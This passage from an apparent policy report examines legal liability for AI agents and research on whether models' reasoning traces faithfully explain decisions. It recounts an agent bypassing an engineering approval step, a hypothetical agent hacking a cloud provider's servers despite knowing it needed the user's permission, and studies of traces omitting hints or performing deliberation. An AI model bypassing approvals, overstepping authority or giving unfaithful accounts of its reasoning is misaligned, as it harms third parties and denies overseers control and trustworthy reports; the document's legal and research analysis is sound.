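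Her claim might fail anyway on the first element, duty of care. Her loss is purely financial, and common-law courts are often reluctant to recognise a duty for such losses or for the way a public body uses its statutory powers. Even if the agency was careless at every stage, it might owe her no damages in negligence, although the appeal tribunal could restore her benefit.

### How much of the harm someone has to foresee

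The group partly addressed the unpredictability of agents by separating the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it happens. A duty of care requires a foreseeable risk of harm, and remoteness requires a foreseeable type of harm, such as financial loss or physical injury. The manner generally doesn't have to be foreseeable. A company that deploys a trading agent might never imagine it stealing from other users' accounts, but the company could easily foresee it losing people money, and that may be enough.

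Under negligence law, a defendant can be liable without having predicted the specific error, which is consistent with Thompson's view and not Matthias's. The type of harm must be foreseeable, but lawyers can describe a type broadly or narrowly. "Financial loss" covers almost anything a trading agent might do, while "loss from theft by software" could clear most defendants. The group admitted that the type and manner of harm can be hard to tell apart, and that general-purpose agents may eventually cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen. The victim would then bear the loss unless lawmakers decided otherwise.

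Some members argued that the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, because everyone in the business knows that agents do unexpected things. They added that how much freedom an agent has is partly a design choice, since somebody decides, for example, whether to let it use a web browser. One member described an agent that had fixed a software bug but needed approval to install the fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval step and installed the fix.

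Taken literally, this argument would make every harm foreseeable, so remoteness would no longer limit liability. The group recognised the problem and thought foreseeability would remain an issue unless a court settled on a defined type of harm. A narrower argument, that each published incident makes one more type of harm foreseeable, seems more persuasive. The Hugging Face break-in happened two months after the paper appeared, and a developer would now find it difficult to argue that nobody expects an agent to hack into another company.

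### The agent that broke in to book a class

The group's own case is about hacking. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y that operates a computer by reading the screen and clicking, much as a person would. She has given it a link to a document, stored by cloud company Z, that contains her phone number and card details. She tells the agent with every new task to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. Y's terms of use warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for whatever it does.

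Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent's reasoning trace shows that it classed the break-in as a high-impact action requiring Alice's permission, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

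To claim in negligence, Z and the identity theft victims need to find somebody who was careless towards them. Y might argue that it had no close relationship with either, and that owing them a duty would mean owing one to the whole world. One reply is that companies like Y intend their products to be used at scale, and that people already expect these companies to fix security flaws.

If a duty exists, the next issue is what each party could reasonably have done:

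- The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions, blocked illegal acts, and told Y how reliably the model asks for confirmation.
- The company that supplied the browser tool has a good defence, because the tool correctly carried out the clicks that the model chose. It might have had to block a website known to be harmful.
- Y could have tested how the agent behaves when something obstructs it and built in approval steps.
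- Alice would have to act like a "reasonable non-technical user". She had already told the agent to ask first, and constant monitoring would be a heavy burden for someone using a general-purpose assistant.
- Z's own security matters too. If it was poor, Z would recover less and might owe something to its customers.

The trace suggests that the agent understood Alice's instruction and set it aside. If so, a better instruction would not have prevented the loss, and any carelessness of hers did not cause it. But a trace is not always an accurate account of how a model reached its decision, so the court could not treat it as conclusive. The court would also have to decide whether a break-in is too remote a result of releasing an assistant for everyday errands. The group accepted that everyone in the chain might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would recover nothing.

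Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that anybody was careless. In one version, the law names several parties, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer, and the victim can claim from any of them. The one who pays can then recover shares from the others, probably according to how much control each had. Those proceedings might take years, so the law could instead choose one company to pay first because it is wealthy or close to the harm. Lawmakers can also prescribe how to divide the loss, as Colorado has with a rule on relative fault. In a jury trial, the jurors may set the percentages.

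| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| What Z must prove | A duty, a careless act by an identified party, causation, and a foreseeable type of loss | That the agent, or a defect in it, caused the loss |
| Who pays Z | Whoever Z proves was careless | Any party that the law names, which can then pursue the others |
| Who bears the loss if everyone was careful | Z | The named parties |
| Who has to untangle the technical evidence | Mainly Z | Mainly the companies, among themselves |
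| What it encourages | Safeguards that a court would recognise, and probably disclaimers | Narrower products and better safeguards, but possibly careless users and fewer products |

Strict liability has a long history in the common law. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been negligent. Some members found the escaping water a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others did not want to class agents with dangerous things.

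One objection to strict liability is that it treats a company that invests in testing the same as one that doesn't. This seems weak, because careful companies should have fewer accidents and so pay less. A more serious objection is that the risk is open-ended. Z might have thousands of customers, and an insurer would find it hard to price that. The group's possible compromises were to restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, to cap the amount, or to cover only victims within one or two steps of the agent.

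Members also worried that users would become careless if someone else always paid for the losses. In institutional decisions, this concern applies to the deployer. If the integrator had to pay for every wrong refusal, the benefits agency would have less reason to give its caseworkers more than two minutes per file. An agency that controls the pace of work should therefore be among the parties the law holds liable.

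### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal claims depend on what a party knew, which is hard to establish when software acted for it. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut it off from outside market prices. Software belonging to B2C2, a trading company, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine tried to have the trades undone for "unilateral mistake", which applies when one party makes a mistake and the other knows about it.

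The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He did not know about the mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognized it as a gross error.

The majority's approach suits software that follows fixed rules, since the programmer has in a sense already made the decision. An agent can choose something that neither its programmer nor its user ever considered. If courts applied the majority's test to agents, a company might escape liability because its agent had surprised it. In the warehouse worker's case, nobody at the integrator knew of her emails when they wrote the prompt, so a court would learn nothing about the refusal by applying the test. The dissenting judge's question could be adapted to ask whether a reasonable official who had read the whole file would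 have recognised an obvious mistake. The group pointed out a drawback of that approach in commerce, which is that traders could not be sure a deal was final until a court had decided what was reasonable. The judges were also dealing with a claim to undo contracts, and nobody knows whether courts would extend either test to other claims.

### Contracts between the companies

The group considered contracts an efficient way to settle responsibility in advance. If a company's agent buys supplies and a human checks the purchases once a week, the company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. A benefits agency could require its integrator to keep logs, correct errors by a deadline and reimburse the cost of successful appeals.

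Contracts generally bind only the parties who made them, a rule called privity. Z had no agreement with the model's developer, and the warehouse worker has none with the agency's suppliers. If the integrator promised to reimburse the agency, the worker could not enforce that promise, and she might never learn that it existed.

The terms also depend on who has more bargaining power. The group expected stronger parties to exclude their own liability, sometimes by stating that agents behave unexpectedly and leaving the customer to accept the risk. If every company in the chain does this, the user at the end bears all the risk, as Y's terms tried to arrange with Alice. Singapore has statutes that restrict unfair disclaimers, and some members thought that, beyond some point, warning of a bad outcome should not free a company from responsibility for it.

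An institution's position differs somewhat from Alice's. A national benefits agency may be able to negotiate the supplier's terms, but a small employer probably has to accept them. Either way, the institution deals directly with the affected person, and it cannot use the supplier's disclaimer as a defence against someone who never agreed to it.

### The EU's rules on defective software

The European Union has chosen strict liability for certain losses. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by its defective product, even if it was not careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly covers software, whether installed or accessed over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer, and for most institutions the provider will be the integrator.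 The developer of a model used as a component can also be liable.

Suppose a hospital's agent leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, and a doctor prescribes a drug that injures her. The patient has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage, and that one caused the other. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The makers have fewer ways out than Y had:

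- A warning that the agent may make mistakes is not enough to make an unsafe product safe.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- A contract cannot limit what the patient may claim.
- If the doctor was also careless, that does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of it from the hospital under national law.

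The integrator and the developer are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from either. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions, so the two companies would probably argue over the prompt. A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under the directive, but the patient can still sue it under national law. A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it builds the system for its own use or substantially modifies one it bought.

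There is also a "development risk" defence for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might raise it for a failure that no known test would reveal. That argument is hard to reconcile with the rule on unexpected behaviour, and judges will have to decide which prevails.

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once the patient has made her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. The disclosure must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the law requires logging functions, leaving them out counts as breaking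 such a rule. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

The law firm Jones Day points out in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that much depends on terms the directive leaves undefined, including "plausibility", "obvious malfunction" and "excessive difficulties". The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The omission of one allergy from a fluent summary is much less obvious, so a patient would probably have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. According to Jones Day, Sweden interprets the presumptions as in effect reversing the burden of proof, although the EU legislators do not seem to have intended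 that.

### Why a refused benefit falls outside

The warehouse worker could use almost none of this. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A wrongly refused benefit or job is a pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability.

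She could try to get round this in two ways, but neither looks promising. If the refusal made her ill, medically recognised damage to psychological health counts as personal injury, but she would still have to show that the product was defective. Defectiveness depends on safety rather than fitness for use, so software that misreads emails may work badly without being defective. She could also argue that the agent had corrupted her data, but that claim is excluded because the agency uses her file for professional purposes.

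The directive leaves claims under national negligence, contract and data protection law unchanged. Discrimination law is often the obvious route for an applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejected. The annex to the Singapore paper notes that such laws are easier to apply to the deployer than to the developer of a general-purpose model.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, after a correction to the original wording, the directive covers products that reach the market from that date. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products unless those products are substantially modified. An agency that bought its system in 2025 would therefore stay under the old rules until such a modification, and it was unclear whether those rules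 covered software.

By early December at least four of the 27 states had adopted their laws. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August, and Germany published its act on 27 October. The number may be higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to finish in the autumn. Others will be late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) records that the Swedish parliament's civil affairs committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027. Ireland had promised to meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not published a draft.

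Member states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, but their laws already differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that keep the development risk defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. It also reports that disclosure rules differ. A Danish court could order a company to compile new documents, but a Finnish court could decide only how the company presents existing evidence, and could not fine it for refusing.

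The German law does the most to help claimants who cannot find out what happened elsewhere in the supply chain. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts there can also order disclosure from suppliers and software companies that are not parties to the case. A patient who sued only the integrator might therefore obtain the developer's test results. But these companies can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and courts do not then presume that the product was defective. A developer would probably claim that its own system prompt is a trade secret.

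### Attempts to fill the gap

The European Commission once proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based lawsuits over AI easier. It could have helped with more kinds of loss, since fault-based claims are not limited to injury, property and data. The Commission withdrew the proposal, and in October 2026 it defended that decision after members of the European Parliament had asked for the proposal back (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

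Italy has its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, which lets anyone harmed by an AI system seek disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. If Italian courts apply this to financial losses, a wrongly refused claimant would be better off there than under the EU directive alone. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

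The European Parliament remains divided over AI liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison suits the product directive better than the law the Commission withdrew. Someone whose charger sets fire to the house can already claim for the damaged property, but someone who loses a benefit because software misread an email usually cannot claim for that loss.

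## Tests of whether a model's stated reasoning explains its decision

Suppose the appeal tribunal asks the agency why it refused the warehouse worker's claim. The caseworker spent two minutes on the letter and can add little to it, so the agency might hand over the model's reasoning trace instead. The trace would probably look good, with orderly steps from the employer's form to the emails to the rule on resignation. Researchers can partly test whether such steps affected the outcome, and they have often found that traces leave out things that did.

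Many researchers already use reasoning traces as explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. About 22% relied on the trace as an account of what happened inside the model. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Faithful, plausible and sound

A plausible explanation convinces the reader. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the answer, and a sound one follows correct reasoning by a relevant standard, such as logic or benefits law.

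Barez and colleagues set several conditions for faithfulness. Each step has to matter, so if you could replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, that step was not a reason. The conclusion has to depend on the stated steps and not on something else. The account must also include every important cause, although it need not describe every internal calculation. They waver over soundness. They accept that a model can reason badly and that its trace can describe the bad reasoning accurately, but they then list soundness among the necessary conditions anyway. It seems better to keep soundness separate, as two versions of the warehouse worker's case illustrate:

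- The letter cites the rule on resignation and quotes an email, but the refusal really came from an instruction in the integrator's prompt to believe employers when accounts conflict. This explanation is plausible and perhaps sound, but it is unfaithful.
- The trace notes that the claimant's statement has spelling mistakes and concludes that the employer is more reliable. If that is what produced the refusal, the explanation is faithful and legally hopeless.

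The claimant is better off in the spelling case, because a tribunal can reject a bad reason that it can see.

The faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning seems to matter even if the tribunal looks at the evidence afresh. If the emails prove that the claimant resigned, the refusal stands, however the model arrived at it. But while one claimant may get the correct result from a fresh hearing, nobody would learn that the integrator's instruction was affecting thousands of others, and a court would be unable to say which party was at fault. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine, where a model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar cases and justify it with textbook knowledge. They argue that the justification could hide systematic errors, even though it would still help a doctor check the diagnosis.

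### How the hint test works

Researchers usually cannot observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and look for it in the trace. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted one.
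4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint. Their share is the faithfulness score.

In an invented example, an agency reruns 200 old claims in which the only issue is whether the claimant resigned. The model finds a resignation in 80 and a dismissal in 120. The agency then adds a hint to every file, a line stating that a senior adjudicator thinks the claimant resigned, and the model changes 50 of the 120 dismissals to resignations. Its reasoning trace mentions the adjudicator in 20 of those 50 cases, so the score is 40%. In the other 30, a claimant could read a page of reasoning about emails and shift changes without finding the remark that led to her losing the benefit.

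The score covers only 50 of the 200 claims. In another 80 the model gave the hinted answer from the start, and in the remaining 70 the hint did not change its answer. Unchanged answers are typical. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many of those traces did not mention the hint either. A few of the 50 answers might have changed even without the hint, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. In those cases a trace that leaves out the adjudicator is accurate.

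*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test is too strict because it assumes that internal computation can be read out as a step-by-step story, and so treats any trace that omits the hint as unfaithful. The objection is fair when the score is used to judge traces in general, but less persuasive for an individual decision, because the claimant would want to know about the adjudicator's remark. The test is too lenient in another respect, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a trace can mention the hint and still include other steps that played no part in the decision, or leave out other causes.

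### Results from 2023 to 2025

The early results, which Barez and colleagues summarise, come from models that developers have since replaced. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often kept choosing that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

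In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues deleted steps from a model's stated reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. When they removed the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12.

In 2025 Anthropic ran the hint test on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. These percentages have become the usual evidence that traces are unreliable, but later work suggests they depended a lot on the models and the wording of the hints.

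### Twelve models with public weights

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied an adapted version of Anthropic's test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

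The type of hint also mattered. The middle column below gives rough office equivalents, which Young did not test.

| Hint | Possible equivalent in a claimant's file | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | An earlier refusal | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | A supervisor's opinion | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contains an answer key | A status code in the database | 69.9% |
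| The automatic grader expects this answer | A rule used in quality checks | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained the answer without permission | Information that the agency should not hold | 79.4% |

The two types with the lowest scores are probably the most common in real files. If the pattern carries over, a trace would be more likely to mention improperly obtained information than the fact that someone had refused the claimant before.

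These percentages depend on how the traces are judged. For the figures above, Young asked one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A different procedure, which accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For expert opinions it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because many traces mention the professor without making clear that the opinion determined the answer. Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two procedures, but Qwen3.5-27B comes first in one and seventh in the other. A small difference in these scores is therefore not a good reason for an agency to choose one model over another.

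The wording of the hints also affects scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study, and Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason.

Young also searched for keywords in the final answers, which are closer to what a claimant would receive. About 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, against 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing information that appears in their traces. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single line without reasons. Either way, a tribunal that sees only the decision letter may miss something in the trace.

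Model size did not predict the scores well. Two models with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 56.3% and 81%. Newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen did better than their predecessors, which suggests that developers can improve traces through training. Training can also make traces less useful. Young recounts that when Anthropic rewarded models for exploiting hints, the traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

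### Answers that are fixed before the trace reaches them

A trace can mention every relevant fact and still mislead, because the model may have settled on its answer before the trace appears to weigh the evidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested for this in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step of the trace, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They treated the answer as fixed once this probability exceeded 30%, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet.

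The model's written reasoning and its internal answer agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the text continued to deliberate after the internal answer had stopped changing. Much of this extra text seems to have had no effect. Replacing it with other text left accuracy about the same, and cutting the trace off where the internal answer stopped changing gave results about eight percentage points better than cutting it off at a random point.

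Readers would find this hard to spot. Three language models judging the text alone classified 82% of the cases they inspected differently from the internal measurements. In the warehouse worker's case, a trace might include a long passage weighing her emails against the employer's form, and the tribunal would reasonably conclude that both had influenced the decision.

This may not apply to the refusal. Agreement depended heavily on the task. For one model it was about 90% on a set of knowledge questions and 4% on a planning task. The method also follows the probability of the *correct* answer, so it would not detect a model that settled early on a wrong one, which is the case a tribunal would care most about.

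### Judging a single trace

A claimant can't tell from a model's score of 70% whether her own trace is among the other 30%. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to judge traces one at a time in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. They looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as skipped steps or an argument built backwards from the answer, and discarded cases they could not agree on.

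Traces were unfaithful for about 23% of correct answers and about 52% of wrong ones. If that pattern held for benefit decisions, traces would be least reliable for the decisions most worth disputing. The results are only a rough guide, though, because they come from exam questions and older models.

Shen and colleagues compared 11 automatic methods with the experts' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged traces that really are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that get flagged. The best method was generally to have a stronger language model read the whole trace. It scored up to 79 on traces from small models. On the common misconceptions, however, it scored only about 50 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more capable models in the study. Random guessing scored about 30. An F1 score of 50 is far too low for a tribunal to rely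 on, because it could mean that half the flagged traces are faithful and half the unfaithful ones are missed.

The experts' labels are also limited because they rest on what a reader can see in the text. Experts would probably label a smooth, complete trace faithful even if it played no part in producing the answer. The problem that Li, Yang and colleagues found is largely of this kind.

### When the model needs the written steps

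METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reached a more favourable conclusion. Its researchers gave models clues to questions that the models could not otherwise answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to notice that use. A model can follow a Stanford professor's opinion without writing about it because the opinion requires no working out, but a clue that takes several steps to decode is harder to use without written reasoning.

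Barez and colleagues agree that traces can be part of the computation in difficult tasks, and they want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task. Their examples include monitors that read models' traces and caught the models cheating. Such monitoring requires only some sign of misconduct in the trace, whereas a claimant needs the trace to include whatever decided her case.

METR's result largely leaves open whether stated reasoning explains routine decisions. A capable model often needs little reasoning to decide whether someone resigned, and the influences that matter, such as an earlier refusal or a preference for one source, are simple. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that stated reasoning may matter less in easy cases. The researchers inserted flawed steps into traces from a model that judged whether requests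 were safe. The model's internal state barely reacted in easy cases, while the changes persisted in hard ones. The study used one model with 4 billion parameters and synthetic requests for music playlists, so it is weak evidence about benefits decisions, but it is consistent with the finding about needless text. An agency might therefore get useful traces for complicated claims, but traces that mostly don't explain the decision for the simple claims that make up much of its caseload. It would have to test its own system on its own cases to be sure.

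### What suppliers give their customers

Young and Li, Yang and colleagues could read the raw traces because the weights of the models they studied are public. An agency that buys access to a leading commercial model sees less, because Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the raw text and offer at most a summary.

With Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the integrator has to ask for the reasoning summary when it sends a request. Otherwise, the agency may have nothing readable to show when an appeal arrives months later. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it cannot correct mistakes in it. Asking for the reasoning in the reply is not a reliable alternative, because several recent Claude models may refuse.

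OpenAI has not always provided reasoning summaries when customers asked for them. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply that appears to come from the company says the older o3 model sometimes left them out, particularly when a request gave it tools, which agents depend on. OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5 by then, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, its current recommendation for most reasoning work, may not have the problem.

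Large customers may be able to negotiate access to a model's full reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon, told those who wanted it for Claude 4 models to contact their account team. Anthropic's current page mentions no such arrangement.

Summarizing a trace can lose more information. The trace might omit the earlier refusal, or it might mention the refusal and the summary leave it out. Only the developer can compare the trace with the summary, so it seems reasonable to hold the developer responsible for the accuracy of its summaries, even if the agency remains responsible for the decision. The faithfulness scores above don't apply to summaries, because the researchers tested raw traces.

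An agency can avoid this extra stage by running an open-weight model. This is realistic because gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest score in Young's main test, at 84.9%. Whether the claimant has a legal right to see the trace and how a persuasive trace affects the caseworker who reviews it are separate questions.

### Deriving the decision from the reasons

Another approach is to make the decision in a way that produces the explanation automatically. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system from researchers at Stanford and other universities that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. It works as follows:

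1. A language model translates the trial's requirements into formal conditions, such as a diagnosis or a minimum test result.
2. The language model looks for each condition in the patient's record. It marks the value as observed, as filled in under a written policy for missing information, or as unknown.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
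4. A related solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.
5. The language model puts the result into ordinary language.

The clinician receives the decision with its derivation, the assumptions behind it and the facts that would reverse it. The warehouse worker might learn that she was refused because her employer's form recorded a resignation, and that she would qualify if she had been dismissed. She could then dispute that entry, and the agency could check it.

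On 363 pairs of patients and trials with existing human judgements, VERDICT had an F1 score of 82.8 when it used GPT-5-mini, against 77.6 for the best method that used the language model alone. It also had the highest score with two other models. Another system with a solver did worse than the best language-model method, so adding a solver isn't enough by itself to improve the score. In a separate blind comparison, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to one competitor's in 13 of 16 cases and to another's in 11 of 16. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because it comes from one clinician and 32 comparisons.

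The paper's test of ordinary language models is perhaps more useful to institutions. The researchers took patients whom a model had rejected, edited each record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the model again. If the reasons were complete and had produced the rejection, the decision should have changed. It changed in only 26.6% to 65% of cases, depending on the method. Bad editing may explain some of the failures, since a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits valid. Still, many patients who fixed everything in the explanation would apparently have been rejected again. An agency could run this test on its own refusal letters without access to any trace.

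Language models also applied a policy inconsistently. Even when the researchers applied the written policy on missing information to each condition separately, the models reached the required decision only 71% to 81% of the time. This would be a serious problem for an agency that has to treat similar claimants alike.

VERDICT guarantees only that changing the listed facts reverses the decision in the formal version of the case. The language model can still make mistakes when it translates the documents into that version. Of 59 disagreements with the benchmark, 10 came from misreading the text. Another 31 came from filling in missing information differently from the benchmark, though a reader can see those assumptions and override them. The patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones.

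The method also suits trial eligibility decisions better than many benefit decisions, because trials have explicit criteria. The warehouse worker's case depends on two people's conflicting accounts of one conversation. VERDICT can record a fact as unknown, but it can't represent how strong the evidence is on each side, so the language model would have to choose which account to accept before the solver started.

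## Experiments with the people who review a model's work

When someone doubts a model's reasoning, the institution usually points to the employee who checks the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. In the warehouse worker's case, this safeguard helps only if the caseworker could have spotted the mistake. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning, from ceremonial review, in which the reviewer just signs. They warn that heavy workloads and fluent output tend to make review ceremonial.

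A reviewer can approve a wrong draft or overturn a right one. A reviewer who approves everything will never overturn a right draft, so a study has to report both kinds of mistake to show whether reviewers can distinguish good work from bad.

### The Colorado unemployment trial

The most detailed trial inside a benefits agency took place in Colorado. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford team's work on unemployment claims with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. The team concentrated on fact-finding, which can take weeks. At this stage, an adjudicator writes follow-up questions because the claimant and the employer disagree or have left something out. The researchers watched adjudicators at work and found that many kept their own spreadsheets of questions to copy and adapt.

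The team built a system in two parts:

1. One model reads the claim and the employer's reply and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift.
2. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. A second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

In the warehouse worker's case, the system might have suggested her conversation with her manager as a topic and drafted a question about exactly what he told her, but it would not have recommended an outcome. Both parts ran on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, because claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own systems. The researchers trained it on questions from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

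Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims arising from resignations. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week and alternated weekly between working with and without the tool, starting with whichever was chosen at random. One adjudicator was promoted and left some claims unfinished, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

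Six people from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send. Their 1,598 comparisons covered the adjudicators' drafts with and without the tool, the model's unedited drafts, and the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

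| Comparison | What the quality reviewers preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool v adjudicator without it | No clear preference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Model alone v original questionnaire | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Adjudicator without the tool v original questionnaire | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) | 105 |
| Adjudicator with the tool v model alone | Adjudicator, strongly (p < 0.001) | 202 |

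The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Adjudicators with and without the tool both followed up on 87% of claims, but those who used it asked slightly more questions when they did, 4.3 instead of 3.8. All eight staff called the tool useful and six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved time.

Participants using the tool produced better questionnaires than those in the agency's records, but so did the control group, and the trial found no difference between the two groups. The original questionnaires came from adjudicators working through a real backlog. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the same kind of staff did better in the trial. The agency chose the participants, who may have been more skilled than average. They had no queue, and the trial's interface put all the relevant information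 in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations. An agency that relied on a before-and-after comparison and a staff survey would have credited the software with an improvement that people also achieved without it.

Magesh and colleagues infer that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and would therefore probably help when caseloads are high. It plausibly would help, but the comparison seems to overstate the model's performance, because the quality reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's. The model's lead over the original questionnaires is also based on only 90 comparisons and could be due to chance.

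The tool may have reduced differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Without the tool, the quality reviewers clearly preferred other adjudicators' drafts to drafts by these two, and with it this gap disappeared. That would be a benefit, since the outcome of a claim should not depend on who handles it, but the finding covers only two adjudicators.

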